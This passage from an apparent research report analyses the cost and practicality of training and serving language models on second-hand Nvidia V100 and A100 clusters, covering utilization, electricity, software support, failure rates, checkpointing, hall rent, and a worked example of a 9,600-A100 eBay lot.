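When DeepSeek moved on to large language models, it added bridges that joined its A100s in pairs at 600 gigabytes per second, which made tensor parallelism possible within each pair. A buyer of plug-in A100s would probably need the same bridges.

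This evidence applies only partly to someone buying used chips. DeepSeek bought new A100s, and its engineers were evaluating their own design. Several dozen in-house developers worked on the software. An and colleagues say the developers cost a small fraction of what the hardware did, which is true for thousands of servers but would not be for 60. DeepSeek has released its job-scheduling software, so a later buyer can build on it. The language-model tests that An and colleagues report used at most 640 GPUs, so they show how well a few hundred A100s can work together but not how well 10,000 can.

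### Measured utilization

An and colleagues timed a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 64 and on 512 GPUs. Each step processed 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. On 64 GPUs a step took 64.1 seconds:

6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP / (64 chips × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 64.1 seconds) ≈ 51%

A step took 9.7 seconds on 512 GPUs, for a utilization of 42%. Eight times as many chips therefore made training 6.6 times as fast, 82% of the ideal gain. An and colleagues report 91%, but that figure doesn't match their step times.

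Part of the loss comes from idle time in the pipeline. With four stages, 64 GPUs hold 16 copies of the model, and each copy gets 256 of the 4,096 sequences. With 512 GPUs, there are 128 copies, and each gets only 32 sequences. If each sequence passes through the pipeline separately, the formula above gives an idle time of 1% with 64 GPUs and 9% with 512. Communication probably explains most of the remaining loss.

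Any cluster of old chips will also spend more of its time on coordination than a cluster of new ones, because each chip gets a smaller share of the batch. A developer can enlarge the batch only so far before the extra text stops helping the model learn, so 7,200 A100s have to divide up about the same batch as 1,000 B200s would.

The table compares these results with runs described earlier. DeepSeekMoE-16B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 2.8 billion active parameters.

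| Training run | Chips | Useful speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 64 A100s | 159 | 51% |
| LLaMA 13B | 512 A100s | 131 | 42% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 A100s | 100 | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 A100s | 76 | 24% |
| EngGPT2 | Mostly A100s | 65 | 21% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512 to 1,024 H100s | 300 | 30% |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300s | 227 | About 10% |

The DeepSeek figures come from short tests of training speed, while the last three rows are averages over long training runs, which usually include some slower periods. The models differ too. Even so, the newer chips did not reach a higher share of their peak than the A100s did. An H100 in the Olmo 3 run did 2.3 times as much useful work as an A100 in DeepSeek's 512-GPU test, although its peak speed on the datasheet is 3.2 times as high.

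A ratio of peak speeds can therefore overstate the penalty for using A100s when a capable team runs them, and understate it when an ordinary team does. EngGPT2's A100s, for example, did about a fifth as much useful work as Olmo 3's H100s. For a group without DeepSeek's engineers, it is reasonable to assume that A100s will reach 30% of peak speed when training a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and 20% for a mixture-of-experts model. The 40% used in earlier estimates is achievable but optimistic.

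An and colleagues also mention a utilization of 99%, which is the share of time their scheduling software had assigned the GPUs to a job. A broker who advertises a cluster as 95% utilized probably means something similar, and that figure doesn't belong in a calculation of training time.

### Electricity

The energy a chip uses per FLOP is its power divided by its useful speed. The servers' other parts and the cooling use electricity as well, so the estimates below double the chip's maximum power. For the B200 this is about right, because Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, before cooling. It is probably too high for the A100, since An and colleagues measured an average of 525 watts per chip in a DGX A100. For an A100 at 40% utilization:

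800 watts / (312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 6.4 × 10¹² joules, or about 1,780 megawatt-hours. The table gives the same calculation for each chip, the number of chips needed to finish the run in six months, and their cost in working nodes at late 2026 prices. Electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip | Electricity for 10²⁴ FLOP (MWh) | Electricity cost | Chips needed | Price of the chips |
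|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 3,330 | $330,000 | 1,270 | $0.2–0.5 million |
| A100, 40 GB | 1,780 | $180,000 | 510 | $1.5–3.1 million |
| A100, 80 GB | 1,780 | $180,000 | 510 | $3.3–5.6 million |
| H100 | 980 | $98,000 | 160 | $3.0–4.8 million |
| B200 | 620 | $62,000 | 70 | $3.5–5.3 million |

At the middle of these price ranges, a cluster of 40-gigabyte A100s costs $1.6 million less than the equivalent H100s and uses about $80,000 more electricity per run. The electricity savings would cover the H100s' higher price after 20 runs, or ten years of continuous use. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would take a little over three years. Electricity is therefore rarely a good reason to prefer H100s to cheap A100s, unless power is expensive and the owner plans to use the cluster for years.

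The 80-gigabyte A100 offers no saving on hardware in the first place, so its extra electricity is a loss from the first day.

V100s look cheapest in the table, but the table uses the same utilization for them as for newer chips. At that utilization, they would stay cheaper than the 40-gigabyte A100s for about six years. At only 20% utilization, the owner would need twice as many V100s, each run would cost $670,000 in electricity, and the saving over A100s would be gone in about a year and a half. A V100 cluster could easily fall to that level on a large model, because the chips have only 16 gigabytes of memory and slower links. For inference, Cao and colleagues estimated that V100s caused about 4 times the carbon emissions of current chips per token with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 41 times with a 70-billion-parameter one, mostly because of their electricity use.

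The amount of power available may matter more than its price. By the same estimates, the 1,270 V100s would draw about 760 kilowatts at full load, the 510 A100s about 410, and the 70 B200s about 140. A small firm is much more likely to be able to get 140 kilowatts than 760.

### Software that no longer supports the V100

Most developers write their training code in PyTorch, an open-source framework that uses CUDA and cuDNN. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and cuDNN is a library of neural-network routines that runs on CUDA.

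All three have dropped the V100 or are dropping it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* quotes the release notes for CUDA 12.9, which said the next major version (CUDA 13) would no longer build programs for the V100's generation or support it in its libraries. Nvidia promised three more years of driver updates, so new drivers for the V100 should stop around 2028.

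PyTorch has followed step by step:

- **Version 2.11** made CUDA 13.0 the default, according to PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*, so an ordinary installation no longer works on a V100. The developers also removed the V100 from their CUDA 12.8 builds, because newer versions of cuDNN don't support it, as PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains.
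- **Version 2.14** is the last with a ready-made build for the V100, based on the older CUDA 12.6.
- **From version 2.15**, V100 owners have to compile PyTorch themselves. PyTorch's *Notice* of September 2026 promises only an automatic check that the code still compiles with CUDA 12.6.

After support ends, the owner of a V100 cluster can keep using PyTorch 2.14 for as long as the drivers run. An organisation that repeatedly trains the same kind of model may hardly notice the change. But code for new models is often written for recent versions of these tools. An engineer then has to adapt it, and this work grows each year.

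Some important routines never ran on the V100. FlashAttention-2, a widely used way to speed up the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, needs an A100 or newer. FlashAttention-3 was written for the H100. A developer on older chips can use slower alternatives, which lower utilization.

The A100's software support is much more secure than the V100's, and a buyer can reasonably expect it to last several more years. CUDA 13 and current versions of PyTorch support the chip, and software developers have a strong reason to keep it working because many clouds still rent it out. Tom's Hardware expects Nvidia to drop Turing next, the generation between the V100's and the A100's, though not soon.

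### A formula for days of training

Chip count, peak speed and utilization are enough to estimate how long a run takes:

Days = C / (n × P × U × 86,400)

C is the size of the run in FLOP, n is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, U is the utilization, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. P should be the ordinary peak for the number format that the run uses, without sparsity. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 500 A100s at 30% utilization:

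10²⁴ / (500 × 312 trillion × 0.30 × 86,400) ≈ 247 days

| 500 chips, 10²⁴ FLOP | 20% utilization | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 926 days | 617 | 463 |
| A100 | 371 days | 247 | 185 |
| H100 | 117 days | 78 | 59 |
| B200 | 51 days | 34 | 26 |

The formula leaves out time lost to breakdowns and does not show whether the model fits in memory, which a buyer has to check first. It also treats n and U as independent, although adding chips usually lowers utilization. In DeepSeek's tests, U fell from 51% to 42% when n rose from 64 to 512. Doubling the number of old chips should therefore cut training time by somewhat less than half.

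## Building and running a cluster from used parts

At published failure rates, a fault would interrupt a training run on 500 A100s every four to seven days. Good checkpointing would keep the lost time to around 5%. Someone building a cluster from used parts has more reason to worry about missing components, defects shared by a whole batch of chips, and finding a place to run the machines.

### Loose chips and missing parts

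A plug-in card fits a standard slot that most servers have, but a module needs a baseboard, a large circuit board that supplies its power and links it to the other GPUs. Each generation needs its own type of board, so an A100 module fits neither a V100 board nor an H100 board. The baseboard also needs a server with the right connectors, power supplies and cooling. A buyer who spends $20,000 on eight A100 modules, at $2,500 each, can't use them without a matching board.

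Complete nodes sell faster than single cards because, as Barkr explains, companies and data centers buy whole nodes, while the buyer of a single card has to find a compatible server. A buyer can also switch on a complete node and test it before paying, which is impossible with a box of modules.

The network takes many more parts. Each node in Cao and colleagues' cluster has four fast network cards and a slower one for management. A 64-node cluster on the same plan would have 256 fast cards. Connecting them without a bottleneck would take about 500 cables and about 20 switches with 40 ports each. The cables have to match both the cards and the switches. If the seller kept the switches, the buyer can't run the 64 servers as a cluster without replacing them. DeepSeek's design, with one card per node, needs far fewer of these parts but limits which models will train well.

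Mismatched firmware, the software stored on the hardware itself, can also leave eight working GPUs unable to exchange data. The versions on the GPUs and the baseboard must be compatible with each other and with the driver. Server makers often give updates only to customers with a support contract, which a second-hand owner may not be able to get. It is much safer to buy nodes that were recently running together, with their switches, cables and configuration records, than to collect the same parts from several sellers.

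### What Cao and colleagues built

The 128-GPU machine cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100 at the time.

Standard inference programs rely on tensor parallelism, which needs fast links between GPUs, so Cao and colleagues wrote their own software. It uses pipeline parallelism instead, and the servers' CPUs move the data while the GPUs calculate.

The tests used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and three workloads: long prompts with short answers, short prompts with long answers, and a sample of real conversations. The table compares the V100 cluster's speed, in tokens per second, with that of one newer chip on the smaller model and eight on the larger one.

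| Model and workload | 128 V100s | B200 | H100 | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 223,936 | 62,651 | 29,343 | 12,451 |
| 8B, long answers | 8,128 | 26,037 | 11,506 | 5,919 |
| 8B, conversations | 21,504 | 43,911 | 9,312 | 4,551 |
| 70B, long prompts | 1,512 | 37,045 | 19,885 | 8,642 |
| 70B, long answers | 2,536 | 24,695 | 10,372 | 5,366 |
| 70B, conversations | 3,520 | 41,857 | 5,265 | 3,402 |

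In the 70B tests, eight B200s were 10 to 25 times as fast as the whole V100 cluster, although Cao and colleagues call the cluster's results competitive. Eight A100s were slightly slower than the cluster in conversations, but twice as fast on long answers and almost six times as fast on long prompts. The A100s and H100s would probably do better today, because they were tested with a much older version of vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, than the B200s were.

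The V100 column may also be unreliable. Its figures for the 8B model are all exactly 32 times the results for four GPUs, and its figures for the 70B model are all exactly eight times the results for 16. They look like the small results multiplied up rather than measurements of all 128 chips. Multiplying them is reasonable if each group runs its own copy of the model. But Cao and colleagues write that going from 4 to 128 GPUs made the 8B model only about 7.6 times as fast. If so, the cluster would reach about 53,000 tokens per second on long prompts, less than a single B200.

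The gap between the V100s' speeds on the two models is also strange. With long prompts, an A100 is about 12 times slower per chip on the 70B model than on the 8B one, roughly as expected for a model nine times as large. A V100 is 148 times slower on the 70B model than on the 8B one. Either the software works badly on large models with long prompts, or the two V100 figures count tokens differently.

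### Counting the whole machine

The headline comparison is between 128 bare V100s at $7,680 and a complete B200 server at $600,000, which makes the V100s 78 times cheaper. With servers and network included, the V100 cluster costs $22,000 at March 2026 prices, 27 times less than the B200 server.

The next table repeats the comparison for the whole machine. The last two columns add three years of electricity at the US price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming both machines run at full speed all the time.

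| Model and workload | Speed per dollar relative to B200, bare V100s | Same, whole V100 cluster | Three-year cost per million tokens, V100s | Same, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 35× | 12× | 0.24 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 8B, long answers | 3.0× | 1.1× | 6.6 cents | 3.1 cents |
| 8B, conversations | 4.8× | 1.7× | 2.5 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 70B, long prompts | 3.2× | 1.1× | 36 cents | 18 cents |
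| 70B, long answers | 8.0× | 2.8× | 21 cents | 26 cents |
| 70B, conversations | 6.6× | 2.3× | 15 cents | 16 cents |

Once the servers are included, the V100s still give more speed per dollar of purchase price in every workload, though only barely in two. Once three years of electricity at American prices is added, they are clearly cheaper in only two workloads. The largest advantage, 12 to 1, depends on the doubtful 223,936 figure.

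Electricity costs explain the change. With long prompts and the 8B model, electricity for a million tokens cost 0.04 cents on the B200, 0.06 on the H100, 0.11 on the A100 and 0.14 on the V100s. With the 70B model, the carbon figures imply costs of about 0.5 cents on the B200, 0.7 on the H100, 1.2 on the A100 and 20 on the V100s.

Even these costs may be too low for the V100s. The energy figures imply that the cluster draws the same 9.2 kilowatts in all six workloads, or 72 watts per GPU including cooling. A V100 can draw 300 watts. If the GPUs averaged 150 watts, plus 20% for cooling, the electricity cost would be two and a half times as high, and the V100s would beat the B200 only with the 8B model and long prompts. The comparison also leaves out staff, repairs and space, which cost more for a 16-server cluster than for one server.

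For large models, Cao and colleagues found that second-hand A100s were the best value over several years. Two of the six researchers also list a company, Quettaflop AI, as an affiliation. If the company has a business in used chips, it would benefit from a result that favours them. This is another reason for an independent test, although the study openly reports the V100's poor energy use.

### A year of breakdowns

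Over one year the cluster had 58 incidents that disrupted service:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Reset of the connection between a GPU and its server | 32 |
| Reset for a software reason | 18 |
| Failed processor | 5 |
| Failed network card | 2 |
| Failed GPU | 1 |

Restarting a program or a node usually solved the 50 resets, and only the eight failed parts needed replacing. Cao and colleagues divide these eight by 128 GPUs to report an annual device failure rate of about 6.25%, but only one of the eight was a GPU, so the GPU failure rate was one in 128, or 0.8%. Processors failed much more often. The cluster has 32 of them, two per server, and about 16% failed in a year.

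One failed GPU is too few to establish a failure rate, and the true annual rate could be as high as about 4%. The log begins after Cao and colleagues had tested the chips and removed the weak ones. It shows that carefully selected V100s can last another year, but a buyer who skips the testing would probably see more failures.

For inference, 58 incidents in a year are easy to live with. For training, nearly all of them would matter.

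### How often a training run would stop

Most large training runs are synchronous, so every chip has to finish its part of a step before any chip can start the next one. A connection reset that disables one GPU for ten minutes stops all the others too. A chip that overheats and slows down holds back the whole cluster without producing an error. At the V100 cluster's failure rate, a run on only 128 chips would stop about every six days.

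Three larger machines provide better estimates for clusters of 1,000 or 10,000 chips. Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, is the most informative about ageing. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that in its early years only about one job a week failed across the machine's 18,688 GPUs. Failures began to rise in July 2015, more than two years after Titan entered service. At the worst point, an average of 12 nodes failed per day.

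By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 GPUs. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assumed one failure a day among the new GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 old ones. A job on 4,000 nodes would then run for 57 hours between failures with only new GPUs and 11 hours with only old ones.

The second machine is Delta, at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on its 448 A100s and five months on its 608 H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, or one every 1.4 hours. But about 60% of these were memory-access errors, which faulty user programs can cause, and many of the others came in clusters or affected no running job. GPU errors other than memory-access errors ended about 119 jobs in 9.6 million GPU-hours. The A100s averaged 51% utilization, so a run that kept them busy might fail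 up to twice as often.

In the third case, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. These chips were new, and the count includes network and software faults.

The table scales each rate to a cluster of 1,000 or 10,000 chips. For example, 419 interruptions across 16,384 chips in 54 days is one interruption per 2,100 chip-days, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would average 2.1 days between interruptions.

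| Evidence | Time between interruptions, 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, early years | 131 days | 13 days |
| Titan in 2017, replacement GPUs | 9.5 days | 23 hours |
| Titan in 2017, old GPUs | 1.8 days | 4.4 hours |
| Delta, A100s | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| Llama 3, new H100s | 2.1 days | 5 hours |
| Cao and colleagues' V100s, all incidents | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |

At the rates seen with the old Titan GPUs, the A100s and the Llama 3 run, a six-month run would be interrupted roughly 50 to 100 times on 1,000 chips and 500 to 1,000 times on 10,000 chips. At the V100 rate, it would be interrupted about 230 and 2,300 times, respectively.

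None of these figures comes from used chips in a long training run, and the counts differ in what they include. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), a study of 10,693 GPUs on three supercomputers, warns that a site's equipment and workload can distort its error rates. Still, a new cluster on a frontier-sized job broke down about as often per chip as Titan's ageing GPUs did. Frequent interruptions are normal in large-scale training, so they are acceptable on a used cluster if it recovers quickly.

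### The cost of checkpoints and spares

Saving checkpoints takes time, and so does recovering from breakdowns. A standard approximation gives the share of running time that a cluster loses to both:

Share lost = s/T + T/(2M) + R/M

Here s is the time to save a checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints, M is the average time between interruptions, and R is the time to restart. The middle term accounts for the work lost in a failure, which is half an interval on average. The total is lowest when T = √(2sM).

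A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 980 gigabytes. Training keeps 16 bytes per parameter in memory, and the checkpoint stores 14 of them because the gradients don't need to be saved. Saving it through a single 25-gigabit network card, like the management card in each of the V100 servers, takes about five minutes. The table uses the failure rate of the Llama 3 run and assumes that training pauses during each save.

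| Chips | Time to save | Time to restart | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 4.1 hours | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2.9 hours | 8% |
| 10,000 | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 55 minutes | 38% |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 10% |

A 5% loss adds about 13 days to the 247-day run on 500 A100s calculated earlier. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs fast storage and automatic restarts, or it wastes more than a third of its time. Cui and colleagues cite research that found a total checkpointing overhead, including storage and recovery, of up to 40%.

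A one-hour restart also assumes that a working node is ready to take over. In one incident on Delta, an A100 node was out of use for 23 hours after an error, mostly because operators let other jobs on it finish before rebooting it. On average, A100 nodes were out of use for 0.88 hours and H100 nodes for 2.2 hours.

Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed all 608 H100s. Keeping the job running 99.9% of the time required 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, when recovery took 2.2 hours, but only 2% when it took five minutes. Cao and colleagues based their 10% reserve on research suggesting that about 90% of GPUs survive five years.

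Spare GPUs are most useful in complete nodes, because a failed processor or network card takes all eight of a node's GPUs out of the training run. A cluster of 510 A100s would need about four extra nodes for a 5% reserve and seven for 10%. At $3,000 to $6,000 per 40-gigabyte chip in a working node, four nodes cost about $100,000 to $190,000 and seven cost $170,000 to $340,000. Spare processors, power supplies, network cards and cables cost much less, and judging by Cao and colleagues' log, a buyer will probably need them sooner than spare GPUs.

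### Testing used chips

Most of the worst chips can be identified early. On Delta, serious errors were about ten times as frequent during testing as in normal operation. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same system, found that four of 848 GPUs produced all of one severe type of memory error. One of the four produced 99% of the nearly 39,000 such errors and kept producing them for 17 days before anyone dealt with it.

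Cao and colleagues stress-tested every component of their used hardware and removed those that were faulty on arrival, then ran the rest under realistic load to find GPUs that would fail early. A buyer who wants to train models should also run a real multi-node training job for several days, because some faults appear only when the links are busy and the chips are hot.

Nvidia's driver records a numbered code for each error, and the codes help to separate a bad chip from bad assembly:

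- **Memory errors.** The chip corrects single wrong bits itself but can't correct two in the same piece of data. An A100 or H100 can then replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one, up to 512 times, though one part of the memory can use up its own spares sooner. A used chip that has already replaced many rows has less life left. On Delta, H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often per chip as A100s, partly because they have more memory.
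- **A GPU that has "fallen off the bus".** The server can no longer reach the chip, often because of a loose connection or contacts damaged by repeated heating and cooling. Transport and reassembly could easily cause the same problem.
- **Link errors between GPUs.** Faulty connectors or poor installation can cause these. On Delta, they ended 54% of the A100 jobs that encountered them.
- **Errors in the A100's control processor.** These ended every job that encountered one. Delta's staff saw them most often during demanding machine-learning tests, so a light test before purchase could miss them.

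A buyer who pays $2,500 per chip and rejects 10% after testing, without a refund, spends almost $2,800 per usable chip. Some sellers accept returns for a few weeks, but a buyer who is still waiting for baseboards can't test the chips in that time.

### Life without a warranty

A warranty is worth little for ordinary failures. Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in two and a half years, and Cao and colleagues lost one of 128 V100s in a year. Both rates are below 1% a year. At 1%, a cluster of 510 A100s would lose about five chips a year, which would cost $12,500 to replace at $2,500 each.

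A defect that affects the whole batch could cost far more. Engineers traced Titan's failures to a manufacturing fault on the cards, not in the GPU chips, and heat made it worse. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of repairs to the GPUs, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. In a later analysis of the cleaned-up data, *SSH-Net* (2026) reports 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or 22%.

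Nvidia had stopped making the part by then, but Oak Ridge could still call on Nvidia and the system's builder, Cray, for help. Nvidia developed a model that was over 90% accurate at the peak in predicting which GPUs would fail, and the partners found or manufactured thousands of replacements. A second-hand owner could not expect any of this help. If half of a 510-chip cluster failed in the same way, replacing the chips would cost about $640,000, assuming the owner could find 255 matching ones.

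Titan's GPUs failed most often about three and a half years into service, and used A100s are now roughly three to six years old. A defect shared by all A100s would probably have appeared by now, though, in the clouds that still rent them out, and Cui and colleagues found no clear upward trend in Delta's error rate during normal operation. But a particular lot may have spent its first years in unusually hot or dusty conditions. Buying from a single data center makes the chips uniform, which helps performance, but it also exposes the buyer to whatever went wrong there.

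The owner also needs people who can diagnose and repair the machines. Cao and colleagues warn that, without support from the manufacturer, an organisation must develop this expertise itself or accept replacing more parts. One engineer at $150,000 a year would cost nearly seven times as much as the V100 cluster. For a $2 million A100 cluster, the same salary is a reasonable expense. Very small clusters therefore make most sense for universities and firms that already employ someone with these skills.

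### The site and its landlord

Older nodes have an advantage over new ones because many can run in ordinary air-cooled halls. The eight-GPU A100 servers in DeepSeek's comparison averaged 4.2 kilowatts each during training. If a hall supplies 10 kilowatts per rack, each rack can hold two of these servers with some margin, so 64 servers need 32 racks. A B200 server can draw 14.3 kilowatts, too much for any rack in that hall. Barkr says new GPU clusters need 50 to 120 kilowatts per rack.

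A cluster of older chips takes up more space and uses more total power than an equivalent new one. The 510 A100s fill 32 racks and draw about 410 kilowatts, three times as much as the equivalent B200s. Some older machines also need special plumbing. Delta's A100s, for example, are liquid-cooled, so a buyer should check the cooling requirements before bidding on retired supercomputer parts.

Heat can be a problem even in a suitable hall. On Titan, the GPUs at the top of each cabinet ran hotter and failed sooner than those at the bottom. An owner with plenty of cheap floor space can leave gaps in the racks and improve the airflow, which may make the chips last longer.

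Space may be hard to find. Barkr cites a record-low vacancy rate of 1.6% in the main US data-center markets in the first half of 2025. A tenant with old, low-power racks should have more halls to choose from, because it can use ones that the newest AI systems can't. But landlords in a full market can still be selective, and they will notice a tenant asking for 400 kilowatts.

Renting space therefore brings back some of the dependence that owning compute is supposed to remove. A landlord will normally want to know who the tenant is and whether it can pay, and the contract may forbid unlawful or dangerous uses. A firm that was priced out of the cloud should have little trouble meeting these terms. A firm that a cloud company suspended over a billing dispute may have to explain the dispute. If cloud companies have refused a group on legal or safety grounds, landlords may refuse it for the same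 reasons.

Losing a lease is usually less sudden than losing a cloud account. The tenant still owns the machines and the checkpoints on them, and the contract may allow weeks or months to leave. But moving is slow. The tenant has to disconnect 64 servers and hundreds of cables, transport them, and test everything again, because the journey can loosen connections and cause GPUs to fall off the bus. If finding a new hall and moving take two months, the tenant loses about as much time as a well-equipped competitor needs for an entire pretraining run.

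An owner with its own building does not depend on a landlord but still depends on the electricity company. A 400-kilowatt supply is ordinary for a small factory but far more than most offices have. Universities and industrial firms that already have such a supply and a room with enough cooling are best placed to use old accelerators.

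## A worked example with 9,600 second-hand A100s

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, a hardware reseller in Minnesota, listed 9,600 A100s on eBay, nearly 19 times as many chips as in the 510-chip cluster just described. Mint reported that the company was asking $59.7 million "or best offer" for the 300 racks. With good software, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of the three target runs, in about four months. Over three years, though, the hall, electricity and staff would cost more than the racks.

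### What the listing shows

Each rack holds four compute nodes and three management nodes. A compute node has eight A100s, two 64-core processors and a terabyte of memory. According to Clubic, it also has eight network cards, one per GPU, that each carry 200 gigabits a second. DeepSeek planned to use one card per GPU in the successor to its A100 cluster.

Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán* reports the seller's claims that the racks came from a large cloud operation and that the compute racks still worked. *Почти 10 000 ускорителей Nvidia, 4200 процессоров AMD* (2026) notes that it is unclear where the machine stood or how long it ran. The seller closed the listing on 28 October because the lot was no longer available. The lot may have sold privately, the owner may have changed its mind, or a broker may have advertised racks it never held. Eleven people were watching the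 listing and one had put it in a shopping cart, but TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* points out that this does not show anyone was negotiating.

The listing is fair evidence that a uniform lot of nearly 10,000 A100s can reach the open market, but poor evidence of what such a lot sells for. If the listing was genuine, this one lot equals about a quarter of the middle guess for a year's supply.

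A completed sale gives a better idea of what the lot would sell for. The US government's auction of Cheyenne, a supercomputer without GPUs, drew 27 bidders and closed at $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*. Its 8,064 processors were selling on eBay for around $50 each, or about $403,000 in total, so the winner paid 1.2 times the value of the main chips. Core 4's asking price was 2.5 times Tom's Hardware's $24 million valuation of the A100s. At Cheyenne's ratio, the lot would sell for about $29 million. One auction of a different kind of machine is weak evidence for a price, but $29 million is also close to Tom's Hardware's estimate for the GPUs, processors and memory together, and it serves as the low price below.

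### Days of training

At 16-bit precision, the A100s have a combined peak speed of 9,600 × 312 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly equal to 3,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, they do about 9 × 10²² FLOP of useful work a day.

| Training run | 25% utilization | 35% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 days | 1.1 days | 0.9 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 days | 11 days | 9 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 155 days | 110 days | 86 days |
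| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 309 days | 221 days | 172 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 21 years | 15 years | 12 years |

The 45% column is unrealistic for a single large run, because DeepSeek's engineers got only 42% from 512 A100s. The lot has much better networking than DeepSeek's cluster had, but a run using all of it would split each batch of text among far more chips. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and each copy occupies eight nodes, with tensor parallelism inside a node and one pipeline stage per node. The 9,600 chips then hold 150 copies. If a step covers 4,096 sequences, as in DeepSeek's test, each copy gets about 27, and a simple pipeline schedule leaves the chips idle 20% of the time. Doubling the batch cuts this to 11%, though the model may learn less from the extra text. A capable team might reach 35%, but 25% is a safer figure for a group training its first large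 model.

Breakdowns would stretch the 110 days to about 123 with fast storage and automatic restarts, or to 178 with slow saves and restarts.

The owner could also split the chips into ten groups of 960, each completing a different 10²⁴ FLOP run in 110 days, probably at better utilization than one run on all the chips. A developer who doesn't yet know which methods work may gain more from ten smaller runs than from one big one.

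### The purchase price is less than half the cost

At the asking price, the lot costs about $19,700 per H100-equivalent. That is near the bottom of the range for used H100s in working nodes ($19,000–30,000) and just below the range for B200s ($20,000–30,000). At $29 million, it would cost about $9,600 per H100-equivalent, roughly half the low end of either range.

Core 4 Solutions charges much more for a smaller, more complete system. Its *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* is listed at $2.6 million, or about $34,000 per H100-equivalent, for 240 A100s with their switches, cables and cooling equipment. The chips have twice the memory of those in the eBay lot, and the price includes a one-year replacement warranty, whereas the eBay lot came with no right of return.

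Power is the larger problem. Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX A100, a server with the same GPUs and very similar processors, lists a maximum draw of 6.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 1,200 nodes would draw 7.8 megawatts, or about 10 with an assumed 30% added for cooling and other losses. The 900 management nodes would add to this, though a developer could leave most of them switched off. Average draw in training would be lower. At the 4.2 kilowatts per server that DeepSeek measured, the cluster and its cooling would draw about 6.6 megawatts and use 57,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $5.7 million a year, or $8.9 million at maximum draw.

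Renting a hall costs about three times as much as the electricity, which the rent usually excludes. Landlords in the main US markets asked a record average of $196.25 per kilowatt a month in the second half of 2025, according to *State of the Market*, a review by CBRE, a large property company. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* forecasts more than $215. Both figures are for tenants who need 250 to 500 kilowatts, and a tenant who needs several megawatts would negotiate its own price. At $196.25, 7.8 megawatts would cost $18 million a year.

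| Cost | Range | Figure used below |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | $29–59.7 million | $59.7 million |
| Moving, installation and testing | $3–8 million | $5 million |
| Hall, per year | $14–20 million | $18 million |
| Electricity, per year | $6–9 million | $6 million |
| Staff, per year | $1.5–3 million | $2 million |
| Replacement parts, per year | $0.5–2 million | $1 million |

The installation range is based on $10,000 to $27,000 per rack, and the staff range on 10 to 20 people at $150,000 each. The low figure for the hall applies if the owner limits the chips' power and leases only 6 megawatts. At a failure rate of 1% a year, replacing GPUs would cost $240,000. The management nodes contain 1,800 processors that could probably serve as spares.

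Running the cluster would therefore cost about $27 million a year. Owning it for three years would cost $146 million, of which the racks account for 41%.

These running costs make the asking price look too high. About 1,330 B200s have the same peak speed as the 9,600 A100s, and at 14.3 kilowatts per eight-chip server they need 2.4 megawatts. Their owner would save almost $13 million a year in hall rent. The B200s would cost $67 million to $100 million in working nodes, so the rent savings would cover their higher price in roughly seven months to three years, not counting the electricity saved. If the A100s sold for $29 million, this would take between three and six years. The A100s make most sense for a buyer who already has an empty hall with enough power, because that buyer would save little on rent by choosing B200s.

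### Renting instead

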